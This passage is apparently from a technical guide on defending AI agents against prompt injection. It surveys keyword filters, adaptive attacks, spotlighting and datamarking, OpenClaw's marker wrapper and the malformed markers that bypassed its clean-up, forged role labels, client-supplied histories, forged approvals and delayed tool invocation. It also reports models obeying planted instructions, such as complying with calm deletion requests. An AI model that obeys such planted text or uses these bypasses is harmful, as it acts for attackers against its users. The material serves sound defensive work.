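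Newer filters do much better on NotInject. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged none of the sentences with one trigger word and 3.5% of those with three. Granite was the most affected, with its rate rising from 1.8% to 10.6%, and LLaDA-Guard flagged none. Most of these filters are for unsafe content in general, though, and a filter that never flagged anything would also score perfectly, because NotInject contains no attacks. Shire and Kim measured both false alarms and attacks caught for two general filters, PromptGuard 2 and Llama Guard 3. These filters raised fewer false alarms on harmless prompts about security than detectors that Shire and Kim had trained on injections, but they caught fewer than half of the attacks.

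Every approach that Shire and Kim tried had difficulty with harmless text about security. Their keyword rules, which almost never fired on the main test set, flagged 337 of 1,472 harmless security-related prompts (22.9%). Their best trained detector scored 0.988 out of 1 on the main set, using a measure that combines precision and recall, but it flagged 31% of the harmless security-related prompts taken from public collections. Moving the threshold did not help much, because the detector gave attack scores of 0.9 or more to nearly a third of the harmless prompts in the security set. Adding harmless prompts that resemble attacks to the training data, much as Li and Liu did, nearly eliminated false alarms on the prompts Shire and Kim had written but left most of the false alarms on the public ones.

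A keyword filter can flag harmless text because of its subject matter, even if the text never mentions security. One of Shire and Kim's detectors scores a text by its single words and pairs of words, so it is in effect a word list with learned weights. It flagged none of their harmless medical texts but 25% of their harmless legal ones.

### Attackers who adapt

All of these tests use fixed collections of attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against attackers who can respond to the defence. Three of the defences were based on prompting, three on training, four on separate filters and two on a hidden signal in the evaluation process. Some target prompt injection, and others target jailbreaks, where the user tries to misuse the model. Most were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks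 had success rates above 90% against most of the twelve.

The filters were tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks such as handling email and workplace chat. A language model proposed an injected text, the system ran it, and the model revised the text using the outcome, which included the filter's confidence score. The model had up to 800 tries per scenario. The table gives the results for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. "Static" refers to a standard attack template from the benchmark.

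| Filter | Legitimate tasks completed | Static attack success | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% |

Li and Liu's retrained filter, later named PIGuard, was the strongest of the four against both kinds of attack. But although it was designed to reduce false alarms, the agent completed only about half as many legitimate tasks with it as without it. Protect AI's filter reduced task completion just as much but gave little protection. It raised the median number of tries before the first successful attack from 13 to 30, which would make little difference to an automated attacker.

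Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The participants collectively broke all 29 scenarios that both they and the automated search attempted, while the search broke 69%. Many of the successful texts did not look harmful, so a filter could catch them only by also flagging a lot of ordinary mail.

They argue that static test sets mislead for two reasons. The sets are small and public, so defenders can fit their defences to them, often by training on similar examples. Attackers also have no reason to limit themselves to the attacks in the set. Against GPT-5 Mini with no filter, the static template never succeeded, while the adaptive search succeeded in 75% of cases.

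These rates are for an attacker who gets far more feedback than a criminal who sends an email and never learns how the filter scored it. They are also for models from 2025, and the results for Claude Opus 5 suggest that newer models are harder to fool. But a better model doesn't improve the filters in front of it.

Follow-up work in 2026 found similar results. He et al. adapted the attack method to test several defences alongside their own, which examines what caused a call. The other defences that had done well against static attacks let through between 29.5% and 82.0% of the adapted attacks. Leong used a language model to rewrite attacks against defences written into the prompt. Within 50 queries, it found a version that always defeated the strongest of these defences on GPT-4.1-mini, although that attack stopped working on the model in later months. It found no successful attack against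 Claude Sonnet 5 in 900 queries.

Leong also found that a model's own caution can depend on wording, much as a filter's does. GPT-5.5 never carried out a deletion request with loud claims of authority in 119 trials, but when the request was calm and claimed no authority, it complied in 84% of 150 trials.

None of the twelve defences checks the user's request for keywords, so the results only partly apply to that kind of check. An attacker cannot edit Dana's message but can choose where to plant the text. An invoice is a good place because people tend to ask for invoices to be paid, not summarised, and a plain request to pay contains none of the listed words.

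### Logging and cheap attacks

Word rules can still be useful even if most of these criticisms are right. They are fast, and *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that they have high precision on known attack wording. Despite their results, Nasr and colleagues call filters a useful but limited part of a wider defence, because filters stop some unsophisticated attacks. Criminals copy phrases from one another, and a pattern that takes very little compute to run will catch the copies.

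The benefit of filtering depends on the model behind the filter. The static template worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro in 30% of cases, so a filter could prevent some attacks. GPT-5 Mini resisted the template every time without a filter. Adding Protect AI's filter therefore prevented no static attacks, but it cut the share of legitimate tasks completed from 72% to 42%. As models learn to ignore well-known attack phrases, a rule that blocks those phrases prevents fewer attacks but still causes false alarms.

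Logging is a better use of keyword matching, since a false flag in a log takes up a reviewer's time but doesn't interrupt the user's task. Speed also matters more here. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) searched more than 1.2 billion web pages for planted instructions using a list of 3,963 known phrases, because running a trained detector on that many pages would have cost too much. Such a search finds only familiar wording, but it can show where known attacks are spreading. A company that learns the wording of one campaign can also search its stored mail for it.

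Reviewing the 517 flags in the invented example at a minute each would still take more than eight and a half hours a month to find 18 attacks. A developer could reduce this time by running the check in logging mode for a few weeks before letting it block anything. Reviewing a sample of the flagged calls would show which ordinary requests trigger the check, and roughly what share of legitimate calls it would have stopped.

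## Marking untrusted text with strings

When the host program fetches an email, its own code makes the request, so the text's origin is known and doesn't have to be guessed from its wording, as it does with a word list. The program can record the origin by adding a marker string to the text before storing it in the history.

Ordinary code and the model both then check for the marker. For example, line 11 of the check on the triggering message blocks a guarded call if the newest user message contains the marker. The developer has also told the model not to obey anything that carries it. Code requires an exact match but the model doesn't, so a marker can work for one and fail for the other.

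### Three ways to mark text

The table shows a line from the supplier's invoice as the model might receive it.

| Method | Marked text |
|---|---|
| Fixed delimiter | `<<Invoice for £640, due on the 30th>>` |
| Delimiter with a random identifier | `<<7c1e Invoice for £640, due on the 30th 7c1e>>` |
| Change to the text itself | `Invoice^for^£640,^due^on^the^30th` |

A fixed delimiter is the same every time, but a random identifier is new for each piece of text, so someone writing an email cannot know it in advance. The method in the last row places the mark throughout the text, so every part of it shows its origin.

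Microsoft usually calls this approach spotlighting, a name introduced by Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*. They tested delimiting, datamarking (the last row of the table) and encoding, which rewrites the whole text in a code such as Base64 that the model has to decode. Each of their 1,000 synthetic documents contained an instruction to drop the task and reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised these documents, the attack succeeded about 60% of the time with no defence, about half as often with delimiters, 3.1% of the time with datamarking and 0% with encoding. Datamarking did not measurably lower scores on four standard language tests, but GPT-3.5 Turbo did much worse on encoded text, and only GPT-4 could decode it reliably.

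Hines and colleagues still advised against plain delimiters, because anyone who learns the system prompt can type the same delimiter into their own text and make the quotation appear to end early. For datamarking, they suggested drawing a new marking string before each call to the model. If the string has $k$ characters from a set of $N$, an attacker has a $1/N^k$ chance of guessing it. With five characters from the 32 punctuation marks on an ordinary keyboard, that is about 1 in 34 million. They also suggested placing the marks at random points, because a text without spaces would otherwise get no marks.

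These tests used 2023 models and one simple, unchanging attack. Spotlighting did worse in later tests with adaptive attacks. Nasr and colleagues tested it alongside a defence that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The standard AgentDojo attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences, and people in their contest found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting. As they describe it, their version of spotlighting puts delimiters around the trusted text, so the result counts more directly against delimiters than against datamarking or encoding.

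*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) raises a different doubt. Google's researchers inserted a marking token every eight characters into an email's sender, subject and body. They found that this worked mainly by breaking up the attacker's key phrases, which made the model less likely to recognise them as instructions. If so, the model was not mainly using the marks to work out where the text came from. The researchers expected the defence to do poorly against attacks in some other languages. Hines and colleagues had admitted that they did not clearly understand why spotlighting helps.

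Developers can combine the methods. *LLMail-Inject* (2025), the public contest described earlier, used delimiters with a random suffix, replaced the spaces with a short random string and told the model not to follow instructions in the marked text. The organisers also kept the exact delimiters secret. Developers of an open-source agent can't do that, so the random part is more important.

Hines and colleagues compared the problem to early telephone networks, which sent control tones along the same wire as the caller's voice. People imitated the tones to make free calls. Telephone companies later moved the control signals to a separate channel, but Hines and colleagues saw no straightforward way to do this in current models. *LTBD* (2026) is a small step toward that separation. It trains four delimiters that exist only as numerical vectors in the model's input, and leaves the model unchanged.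 An email cannot contain these delimiters because they have no text form, but the email and the delimiters are still part of the same input sequence.

### Exact and loose readers

A program that compares strings treats a marker with one extra space as a different string, but a model may still read it as the marker. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how far models accept such inexact copies. The planted text in their attacks imitates the layout of a function result, without giving instructions, so that the model mistakes part of it for data from a trusted program. For example, the body of one email might contain text laid out like a second email from Dana's bank. Any parser would still find one email, but the model may report two.

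Six models answered questions such as who wrote the first comment in a list. The data were in JSON, a format that separates names and values with quotation marks and braces. The attacker's quotation marks were escaped, meaning each had a backslash in front so that a parser would treat it as plain text. The attack still succeeded in 31.3% to 43.3% of cases, depending on the model. On GPT-5.2, the success rate was 41.8% with escaped quotation marks, 43.3% with curly ones and 38.8% with dollar signs, so the choice of character hardly mattered. Imitating the complete structure mattered more. When the planted fields did not form a valid whole, success rates across the models fell to between 11.8% and 20.0%.

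Escaping is the usual remedy for injection on the web, and some developers apply it to prompts without intending to, because their template tool does it by default. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) tests the assumption that the default HTML escaping in Handlebars, a template tool for web pages, also protects the boundaries in a prompt. HTML escaping changes angle brackets and a few other characters but leaves delimiters made of square brackets unchanged.

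Random identifiers did better in tests by Choi and colleagues, who added a six-character code to every field name in the JSON and told the model to trust only names that carried it. Attack success fell to 3.0% or less on every model. The two Claude models lost about five and seven points of accuracy on ordinary questions, and the other four hardly changed. Attack success stayed at or below 3.0% even when the attacker had the right code, so secrecy cannot explain the protection. The extra instruction may have made the models more careful, or the unusual names may have made the imitation harder to read.

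Secrecy did matter for web pages, where the code identified a button for the agent to click. Missing or wrong codes never worked, and correct ones worked in 60% to 100% of cases. In a real browser agent, the host program requires an exact match, so a wrong code doesn't select any button.

When Choi and colleagues moved on to testing full agent tasks with GPT-5.2, random field names only cut attack success from 49.1% to 28.7%. Most of the surviving attacks added a false item to a list, such as a transaction in an account history. When the agent totalled the list, it included the false item even though the item had the wrong code.

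### OpenClaw's wrapper

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on its user's own computer and connects a model to messaging apps, the web and the command line. It appeared in November 2025 under another name, became very popular within weeks and attracted a lot of security research. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) counts 470 security advisories between 31 January and 15 April 2026. Only 11 concerned the text the model reads, and most of the rest were faults in the surrounding software.

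OpenClaw's threat model treats fetched pages, emails and automatic notifications as a trust boundary, guarded by tags with a random part and by a security notice. OpenSkyNet's *external-content.ts*, a public copy of the wrapper's source code, shows the steps:

1. The program searches the untrusted text for anything that resembles one of its own markers and replaces it with a placeholder.
2. It generates eight random bytes and writes them as 16 hexadecimal digits.
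3. It puts an opening marker before the text and a closing marker after it. Both carry the name `EXTERNAL_UNTRUSTED_CONTENT` and the identifier, and a line inside gives the source.
4. It adds a notice in front, which warns the model not to treat the text as system instructions and not to run commands that the text mentions unless the user's request calls for them.

The program also compares the text with 14 patterns typical of injections. It logs any match but still lets the text through, which is the cautious way to use word lists.

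Eight bytes allow $2^{64}$ identifiers, about 18 billion billion. If an attacker sent a billion emails with one guess in each, the chance that any guess was right would be about 1 in 18 billion. The program also draws a new identifier for every wrapper, so an old one is useless. *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* (2026) describes two attacks on an earlier defence that picked its separators from a fixed, public pool. An attacker could prepare for every separator in the pool, or get the model to reveal one in an answer and use it in a later request. A fresh separator for each request prevents both attacks.

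An attacker gains almost nothing from knowing the identifier. The clean-up in step 1 removes any well-formed copy of the marker, even one with the correct identifier. A malformed copy that gets past the clean-up has to fool only the model. Nothing makes the model compare 16 digits at the top of an email with 16 digits further down, and the notice in the copied code includes no instruction to do so. The defence therefore depends on how many malformed copies the clean-up can recognise.

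### Additions to the clean-up

At first the clean-up recognised few altered markers. In February 2026, McCauley, Schulz and colleagues found in *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw* that a marker with one extra character or word survived. When the model read a test page that used this weakness, it ignored the user's request and ran code. Later that month, Mint Security's *When AI Agents Browse Unprotected* examined version 2026.2.9. In that version, the clean-up matched the marker's name in any mix of upper and lower case, but only with exactly three angle brackets on each side, so a marker with a different number of brackets went through. It also converted full-width letters and brackets, which are common in East Asian typesetting, to their ordinary forms.

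The project's contributors then extended the clean-up several times.

| Variation | Why it got through | Change to the clean-up |
|---|---|---|
| Spaces or tabs in the name | The pattern required underscores | The pattern accepts either |
| Invisible characters inside the name | They split the string without changing how it looks | The program removes six such characters before matching |
| Other characters shaped like angle brackets | The program converted only the full-width kind | It converts 14 pairs |
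| Tokens that mark roles in a model's own format | The program looked only for OpenClaw's markers | It strips the tokens of several model families |

urianpaul94 and frankekn addressed the spaced forms of the markers in *fix(security): harden replaceMarkers() to catch space/underscore boundary marker variants*. Their code comment explains that models may still read these forms as trusted boundaries. OpenClaw's *fix: harden external content marker sanitization* handles invisible characters, including zero-width spaces and soft hyphens.

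The last row of the table concerns the special tokens that separate system, user and tool text in the model's input. According to OpenClaw's documentation page *Prompt injection*, software for running open models locally sometimes turns the typed characters of such a token into the token itself. An email could then appear to contain a new message from the user. OpenClaw now strips these strings for Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Phi and gpt-oss models. OpenAI and Anthropic do their own filtering.

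*Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026) compares prompts with identical characters, in which a forged role marker either keeps its special token or becomes ordinary text. Much of the attack's effectiveness came from the special token. The standard clean-up covers only the tokens that a model's configuration declares special. The 400 most downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, had 67 distinct configurations. In 33 of them, the clean-up left intact the tokens that surround function results, where text such as a stranger's email arrives. Removing the real tokens doesn't stop every attack, since *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) describes attacks that use ordinary text resembling them.

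*Invisible Characters, Visible Damage*, by Wu Long, describes another fault in the clean-up. The program searched a copy of the text without the invisible characters, then used the positions it found to edit the original. Because the two versions differed in length, the edit could land in the wrong place and leave a forged marker intact. Wu Long proposes editing the version that the program searched, on the grounds that invisible characters carry no meaning. That isn't quite true, because Persian spelling uses one of the six and many emoji depend on another. Removing them does little harm in the copied code, since the program leaves a text alone unless it contains the marker's name.

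This kind of clean-up is a deny-list, which removes the forms it names and passes everything else. It works when the set of dangerous forms is finite, as it is for a parser with a published grammar. No published grammar lists what a model will read as the end of a quotation, and the dollar signs in Choi and colleagues' test show that an imitation can work even when it looks very different from the original. Dangerous forms also don't have to imitate the wrapper. McCauley and colleagues noted that OpenClaw's system prompt used other tags, for example around the model's reasoning, and that the program did not filter those from web pages.

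A developer could also strip quotation marks, brackets and similar characters from untrusted fields. When Choi and colleagues tried this, attack success on JSON fell to 3.0% or less, but accuracy on ordinary questions dropped from 81–85% to 68–72%, because web addresses and file paths need those characters. On web pages the attack still worked up to 26.7% of the time. Datamarking has an advantage because its marks continue after a forged closing marker, but Hines and colleagues warn that it may not work on program code.

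### Text that never gets a marker

Wrapping protects only the text that passes through the wrapper. Mint Security searched OpenClaw's code for every place that called the wrapper. It found that pages fetched with the built-in web function were marked, but the output of shell commands was not, although an agent can fetch the same pages with a shell command. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, gave its members an instruction file that used shell commands for every visit, so posts by strangers reached the model unmarked.

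Mint Security found two smaller gaps in the same version. Results from one of the three search providers arrived without markers until version 2026.2.12. The code that wraps incoming notifications ran only for sessions whose names began with "hook:", so it skipped scheduled jobs, whose names began with "cron:". Some gaps have since been closed. For example, *fix(security): harden untrusted web tool transcripts* wraps the output of OpenClaw's browser by default. The documentation still lists three settings that turn wrapping off, meant only for debugging.

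Untrusted text has also entered by less obvious routes. Imperva's *Compromise OpenClaw with Prompt Injections in Message Objects* reports that instructions hidden in message objects reached the context that OpenClaw reserves for its authenticated user. GitLab's *GHSA-gfmx-pph7-g46x* (2026) records that output from background programs ended up in trusted system events. This was a fault in role labels more than in markers.

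Suwansathit and colleagues trace most of OpenClaw's weaknesses to a design in which each part of the program applies its own trust rules where it handles data, and no single boundary covers them all. A developer who adds a new way to fetch text has to remember to add the wrapper. McCauley and colleagues recommend sending all traffic to the model through one point. A program there could mark every function result unless a developer has exempted it, so a developer who forgets a step would cause too many marks instead of too few. However, Dana's own files, read through the same functions, would also be marked as untrusted.

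Pasted text, like the customer's message that Dana copied into her request, also gets no marker. OpenClaw's documentation tells users to treat pasted instructions, logs and code as hostile, but this relies on the same person who chose to paste them. A chat window could detect and mark pasted text, but the marker wouldn't distinguish hostile text from text the user wants the agent to follow, such as a colleague's list of steps.

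Markers can also disappear after the host program has added them. When a conversation grows too long, many agents have a model summarize the older messages. The model may not copy the markers, so text from a stranger's email can appear in the summary unmarked. OpenClaw now leaves the detailed metadata of function results out of the model's input for this step, but the rest of the results still goes in. The host program could mark the entire summary as untrusted whenever any of its sources was untrusted, but the markers would then also cover Dana's own requests.

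OpenClaw's documentation also suggests using a separate reader agent, with no powerful functions, to summarise untrusted text for the main agent. This limits what the reader agent can do if an injection succeeds. The summary still needs a marker, because an attacker may have influenced its content.

### Markers in a harmless message

A correctly placed marker can still make a check give the wrong result. OpenClaw extracts the text of attached documents, wraps it in markers and adds it to the prompt. Suppose Dana's assistant does the same, and she attaches the supplier's invoice and writes "Pay this". Her message now contains a marker, so line 11 blocks the payment. With this rule, she could never attach a document and ask for anything that involves a guarded function.

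The check could instead skip the text between the markers and test only Dana's own words. It then has to find exactly where the wrapped text ends, and a forged closing marker could make the code, like the model, treat untrusted text as Dana's. The random identifier protects against this because the host program generated it and can store it. The check can look for that exact string and ignore imitations, even ones that would fool a model.

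Searching for stored identifiers also avoids blocking calls that only mention the marker's name. If a developer asks the assistant to email a colleague a question about the `EXTERNAL_UNTRUSTED_CONTENT` marker, a check that searches for the name alone would block the email, but one that searches for stored identifiers would allow it. If the developer pastes in an old log with the question, however, the log may contain a real identifier from an earlier email, and the check would then block the call. Blocking would be correct if the model were acting on a stranger's words in the log, but not if the developer only wanted to forward it.

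## Trusting the role label on a stored message

The check on the triggering message has to find the message that Dana wrote before it can test the words. Line 6 of the pseudocode takes the newest message with the role label "user". The host program attaches that label and may attach it to text from many places, so the check is only as reliable as the code that writes the labels.

### Who writes into the history

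Suppose Dana's assistant now does more of the shop's work. The table lists who or what can add text to its history.

| Writer | Example in Dana's shop | Whose words the text may contain |
|---|---|---|
| Dana | She types a request or pastes in a message | Hers, or those of anyone she quotes |
| The application | It adds her calendar to her request | Those of anyone who sent her an invitation |
| Another agent | A bookkeeping agent asks the assistant to chase an unpaid invoice | The other agent's, and those of any document it read |
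| A scheduled job | A nightly program reports the day's orders | Customers', from their order notes |
| A webhook (an automatic message from one program to another when something happens) | The payment service reports a payment | The buyer's, from the payment reference |
| A summariser | A model condenses last week's conversation | Everyone's, reworded by the model |
| A client that sends back the whole history | A chat page in a browser returns all earlier messages with each new one | Those of anyone who can alter what the browser sends |

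Line 6 is right only when Dana types the words herself. Model providers offer only a few role labels, so developers have to assign all these writers to them. A model normally responds to the newest user message, so a developer has a good reason to store a scheduled job's text as a user message.

Text from strangers can also end up under higher-priority labels. OSV's *CVE-2026-24764* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, describes a case in OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Up to version 2026.2.2, OpenClaw could copy a Slack channel's topic and description into the system prompt, so anyone who could edit the description could write under the highest-priority label. Version 2026.2.3 fixed the flaw.

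### OpenClaw's provenance advisories

OpenClaw can run several sessions, each with its own history, and one session can send a message to another. GitHub's *GHSA-W5C7-9QQW-6645* (2026), a security advisory from February, reports that OpenClaw stored these messages under the label "user" with no record of where they came from. If one session had read a hostile web page, it could pass on the page's instructions, and the receiving session would store them just like a request from its owner. A check that looks at the message that triggered a function call would treat those instructions as the user's request and probably allow the call.

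OpenClaw's contributors added a provenance field, a structured record of where a message came from. A message from another session now carries the value `inter_session` in that field, but its role is still "user", because the model providers' interfaces expect that. The contributors also had to change the code that reads transcripts and memory so that it uses the field. The model never sees the field, so OpenClaw adds a visible note, "[Inter-session message]", when it rebuilds the model's input. An origin check would need its own change, such as this version of line 6:

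```
 6          if message.role is "user" and message.source is "person":
```

Here `source` stands for the provenance field. A check that accepts only a named source is safer than one that rejects named sources. A check that rejected only `inter_session` would accept every message that OpenClaw stored before the upgrade, since those messages have no provenance field.

In March, researchers found that clients could forge the field. GitHub's *GHSA-6XG4-82HV-CP6F* (2026) reports that OpenClaw reserved some provenance fields for a component called the ACP bridge, but identified the bridge by what a client said about itself when connecting. Any client with an ordinary operator login could claim to be the bridge and fill in the reserved fields. OpenClaw now requires a permission that the server has verified.

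The faults fixed in April concern the system channel, which OpenClaw uses for events it trusts. GitHub's *GHSA-jf56-mccx-5f3f* (2026) reports that the contents of wake hooks, a kind of webhook, entered this channel instead of arriving as untrusted events. The sender had to log in, but a login identifies only the program that delivers a message. If Dana's payment service used such a hook, the login would correctly identify the service, but a buyer could have written the payment reference.

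GitHub's advisory on background programs describes the same fault, which let the programs' output carry injected instructions into later turns. In Corgea's *Agent hook events could enqueue trusted system events from unsanitized external input*, the text came from hook names, which outsiders could supply. GitLab's *GHSA-57r2-h2wj-g887* (2026) concerns scheduled jobs that a webhook started. Their output could reach the main session without the flag `trusted: false`, and OpenClaw then showed it as a trusted event because it treated a missing flag as a sign of trust. According to Corgea, the fix passes the flag through the functions that deliver the output.

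| Fault | Affected versions | Fixed in | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages between sessions stored as user messages | Up to 2026.2.12 | 2026.2.13 | High (7.1) |
| Reserved provenance fields open to ordinary clients | Up to 2026.3.24 | 2026.3.28 | High (7.1) |
| Wake hooks in the system channel | Up to 2026.4.2 | 2026.4.8 | High (8.5) |
| Background output in the system channel | Up to 2026.4.2 | 2026.4.8 | High (7.3) |
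| Hook names in the system channel | Before 2026.4.10 | 2026.4.10 | Critical (9.3) |
| Scheduled jobs' output in the system channel | Before 2026.4.20 | 2026.4.20 | Low |

The scores use CVSS, a standard scale that runs to 10. The first comes from GitLab's *GHSA-w5c7-9qqw-6645* (2026) and the second from OSV's *CVE-2026-41299* (2026). The first uses an older version of the scale than the rest, so the two scores of 7.1 are not strictly comparable.

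The last two rows describe nearly the same mistake, yet one is rated critical and the other low. The critical score, from OSV's *CVE-2026-43534* (2026), assumes an attacker who needs no login. According to GitLab, the other is rated low because a wrong label can strengthen an injection but doesn't directly bypass the login, the rules on tools or the sandbox. That holds only if none of those protections depends on the label. For example, if an agent releases payments based on the label, a wrong label bypasses the payment rule.

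If OpenClaw's events are stored under the label "system", line 6 skips them, and the April faults don't change which message the check selects. But the faults may make the model more likely to obey the stranger's text, and the check would then evaluate the resulting call against Dana's last message.

### Histories that come from the client

Some chat pages keep the conversation in the visitor's browser and send all of it to the server with every new message. If the server doesn't check that history, the visitor controls every label in it. In Dana's earlier cases the attacker was a stranger writing to her, but here it is the agent's own user. Suppose her shop's website has an assistant that can look up orders and issue refunds. A customer could send a history containing a fake function result, correctly labeled and formatted, that lists a parcel as lost.

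Strands Agents warns that a forged result like this can steer the model's next step in either version of its toolkit. If the supplied history ends with a function call, the Python version also runs that function without first calling the model, so whoever wrote the history chooses both the function and its arguments. This behavior is deliberate, since Strands Agents lists it among the new features of a release.

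An origin check that runs just before execution receives such a call, unlike one that runs on the model's output, but it then looks for the newest user message in the same forged history. The customer can write that message too, without any marker or keyword.

Strands Agents advises developers to build the history only from their own application's records. If they have to accept a history from a client, they should delete function calls from the end until the last message contains none, because deleting one message can leave another with a call at the end. Any forged results earlier in the history still reach the model.

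This clean-up is easy to get wrong. Pydantic AI, a Python toolkit for agents, had one that ran by default. NVD's *CVE-2026-65975*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes how it failed:

1. The program worked out which message was last.
2. It cleaned the messages, and the last one turned out to be empty, so the program dropped it.
3. The message before it, which contained a forged call, was now the last.
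4. The program did not inspect that message, and the agent ran the call with the client's arguments.

The forged call also skipped any guardrail that developers had attached to the model's requests. It did not run functions that needed a person's approval. Versions 1.107.1 and 2.5.0 fixed the fault.

Amazon's AgentCore harness, a managed service that runs agents for customers, had a similar fault. AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) reports that, before 31 July 2026, a logged-in user could run any function configured on a harness without involving the model. The service now rejects any request that ends with a function call. AWS's *Security and access controls* says that AgentCore Runtime, where developers deploy their own agent code, has no such protection on the server.

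AWS has a sounder test for functions that run on the client. Its harness keeps the model's call on the server, and a result from the client can resume the function only if it matches a pending call. The server therefore doesn't have to work out whether the client's history is genuine. A match proves that the model asked for the result, but it doesn't prove that the result is true.

Even a person's approval can be forged if the host program reads it from the history. NVD's *CVE-2026-18236* (2026) describes this flaw in Google's Agent Development Kit. Someone who could add events to the session history could forge the reply to a confirmation request, and the kit would run the function without checking that it belonged to the agent, that it needed confirmation, or that its arguments matched the original call. Google rated the flaw critical, at 9.3. An approval button is therefore safe only if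 the click reaches the host program through a channel that others who can write to the history can't use.

### Untrusted text in a mock function result

Since function results rank last among the role labels, a developer might relabel untrusted text on purpose. For example, the host program could add a call that the model never made and store the customer's message that Dana pasted into her request as the result. Line 6 would then test only Dana's own words, which would be an improvement if the program could tell which words she had pasted.

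Gros and Gleave (2026), in *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*, expected that the model would also become harder to fool. They tested seven models as judges of other models' answers, which were the untrusted text. The models had to mark a maths answer as correct or incorrect, score an answer from 1 to 10, or choose the better of two answers.

Each task had five layouts. The first put everything in a single user message. The second moved the judge's instructions to the system message, and the third also moved the answer into a mock function result. The last two repeated the second and third with a warning not to trust the answer.

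To attack every layout equally hard, Gros and Gleave had a language model propose a text, try it on 20 questions and revise it over seven rounds. They ran 18 such searches for each combination of task, model and layout, using three attacking models, and then tried the best text from each search, unchanged, on 60 new questions. The table shows how often, on average, these texts got a false "correct" on the maths task.

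| Judge | Single user message | Instructions in system message | Answer in mock result | Warning, no mock result | Warning and mock result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 28% | 43% | 60% | 2% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71% | 75% | 97% | 65% | 94% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 58% | 66% | 91% | 36% | 28% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 43% | 57% | 91% | 52% | 85% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 48% | 26% | 53% | 34% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5 Flash | 50% | 52% | 80% | 36% | 68% |
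| Qwen3 8B | 89% | 91% | 100% | 81% | 99% |

The mock result often made the attack more successful. Against GPT-5.4, a warning alone cut the attack's success rate from 43% to 2%, but with both the warning and the answer in a mock result, the rate was 63%. Across all three tasks, Gros and Gleave could make 60 comparisons between layouts with and without the mock result. The mock result clearly raised attack success in 29 and lowered it in one (Gemma 4 with the warning). The other 30 were inconclusive, partly because the strength of the attacks found varied a lot between searches.

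The task of choosing between two answers was much harder to attack, perhaps because the attacker did not know which position the planted answer would be in. On the scoring task, a program took the first score it found in the judge's reply, so an attack could succeed by getting the judge to repeat a high score before giving a low one. When Gros and Gleave reran the test with a program that took the last score, the mock result was worse in 11 of 18 comparisons.

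Many of the successful texts claimed that someone had already verified the answer. Gros and Gleave suggest that models accept this claim more readily in a function result because functions are usually a source of accurate facts in training. In their account, a role label has to convey both where a text came from and how much to trust it. A web search result should have no authority to instruct the model, but it often provides more accurate information about the world than the user does. A rule that gives instructions in function results the lowest priority doesn't settle whether the model should accept the facts in them.

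An earlier and much smaller test of SecAlign, the training method against injection, suggested the opposite. A mock function result held the attack success rate on GPT-4o mini to 1%, but the attack was simple and unoptimised. Gros and Gleave also used the models' default settings, under which most of them did little extended reasoning. When they replayed the maths attacks on GPT-5.4 mini with a medium amount of reasoning, success with the mock result fell from 97% to 27%, though a fresh search against the reasoning model might have found better attacks. Their judges also weren't agents in the middle of a task, so the percentages don't carry over to Dana's assistant. A developer who relabels text to help a check should still test whether the model becomes easier to mislead.

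### What makes a label trustworthy

An origin check can rely on a label if the host program writes it when the text arrives, based on the route it took. At that point, the program can distinguish a keystroke from a webhook or a message from another session. The label needs its own field because the provider's roles are too few to separate these sources, and a message without a label in that field should count as untrusted.

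The route also has to identify the sender reliably. In its security guidance, AWS tells developers to take a user's identity from the login, not from a value the client supplies. Suwansathit and colleagues found that 119 of the 470 OpenClaw advisories concerned its connections to messaging apps. One recurring cause was that the code recognised senders by details that can change on the messaging platform. If Dana's assistant identified her by her display name, anyone who took the same name could give it orders.

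No client or connected device should be able to set the label. OpenClaw had this problem again after April. According to OffSeq's *GHSA-3c6j-hq33-3jv4*, a device paired with the agent could forge command-execution events, and the server accepted them as genuine until version 2026.5.18. An attacker first had to control a paired device. If the history has to leave the host program's storage, the program can sign its records so that changes are detectable. Signing belongs with the designs that track origin outside the text.

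Finally, the label has to stay correct when messages are copied or summarised. In OpenClaw's scheduled jobs, a single step that drops a flag can turn untrusted output into a trusted event. Summaries are harder to label, because one paragraph may combine Dana's request with a stranger's email. If the host program stores that paragraph as a user message, line 6 may select text that Dana never wrote. The program could give summaries their own source value and keep Dana's messages word for word beside them. The check could then still find her last request, but the history would be longer.

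## Instructions that wait for a later turn

Even when every role label is correct, the newest user message may have nothing to do with the call that follows it, as in the invented conversation that ended with "Yes, thanks". In an attack that researchers call delayed tool invocation, text planted in untrusted content tells the model to wait for a later event and then make the call. The non-profit organisation MITRE includes this attack in a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE's *Delay Execution of LLM Instructions* explains that some agents withhold certain functions only during the turn in which untrusted text is present, so an attacker can avoid the restriction by waiting.

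Planted text usually reaches the later turn because the function result stays in the history. The model may also repeat the text in its own reply, where it is labeled "assistant" and has no marker. Deleting the original email would then no longer remove it. Summaries and memory entries can carry it even further. A check that reads only the newest user message does not detect the text in any of these places.

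### Gemini's successive checks

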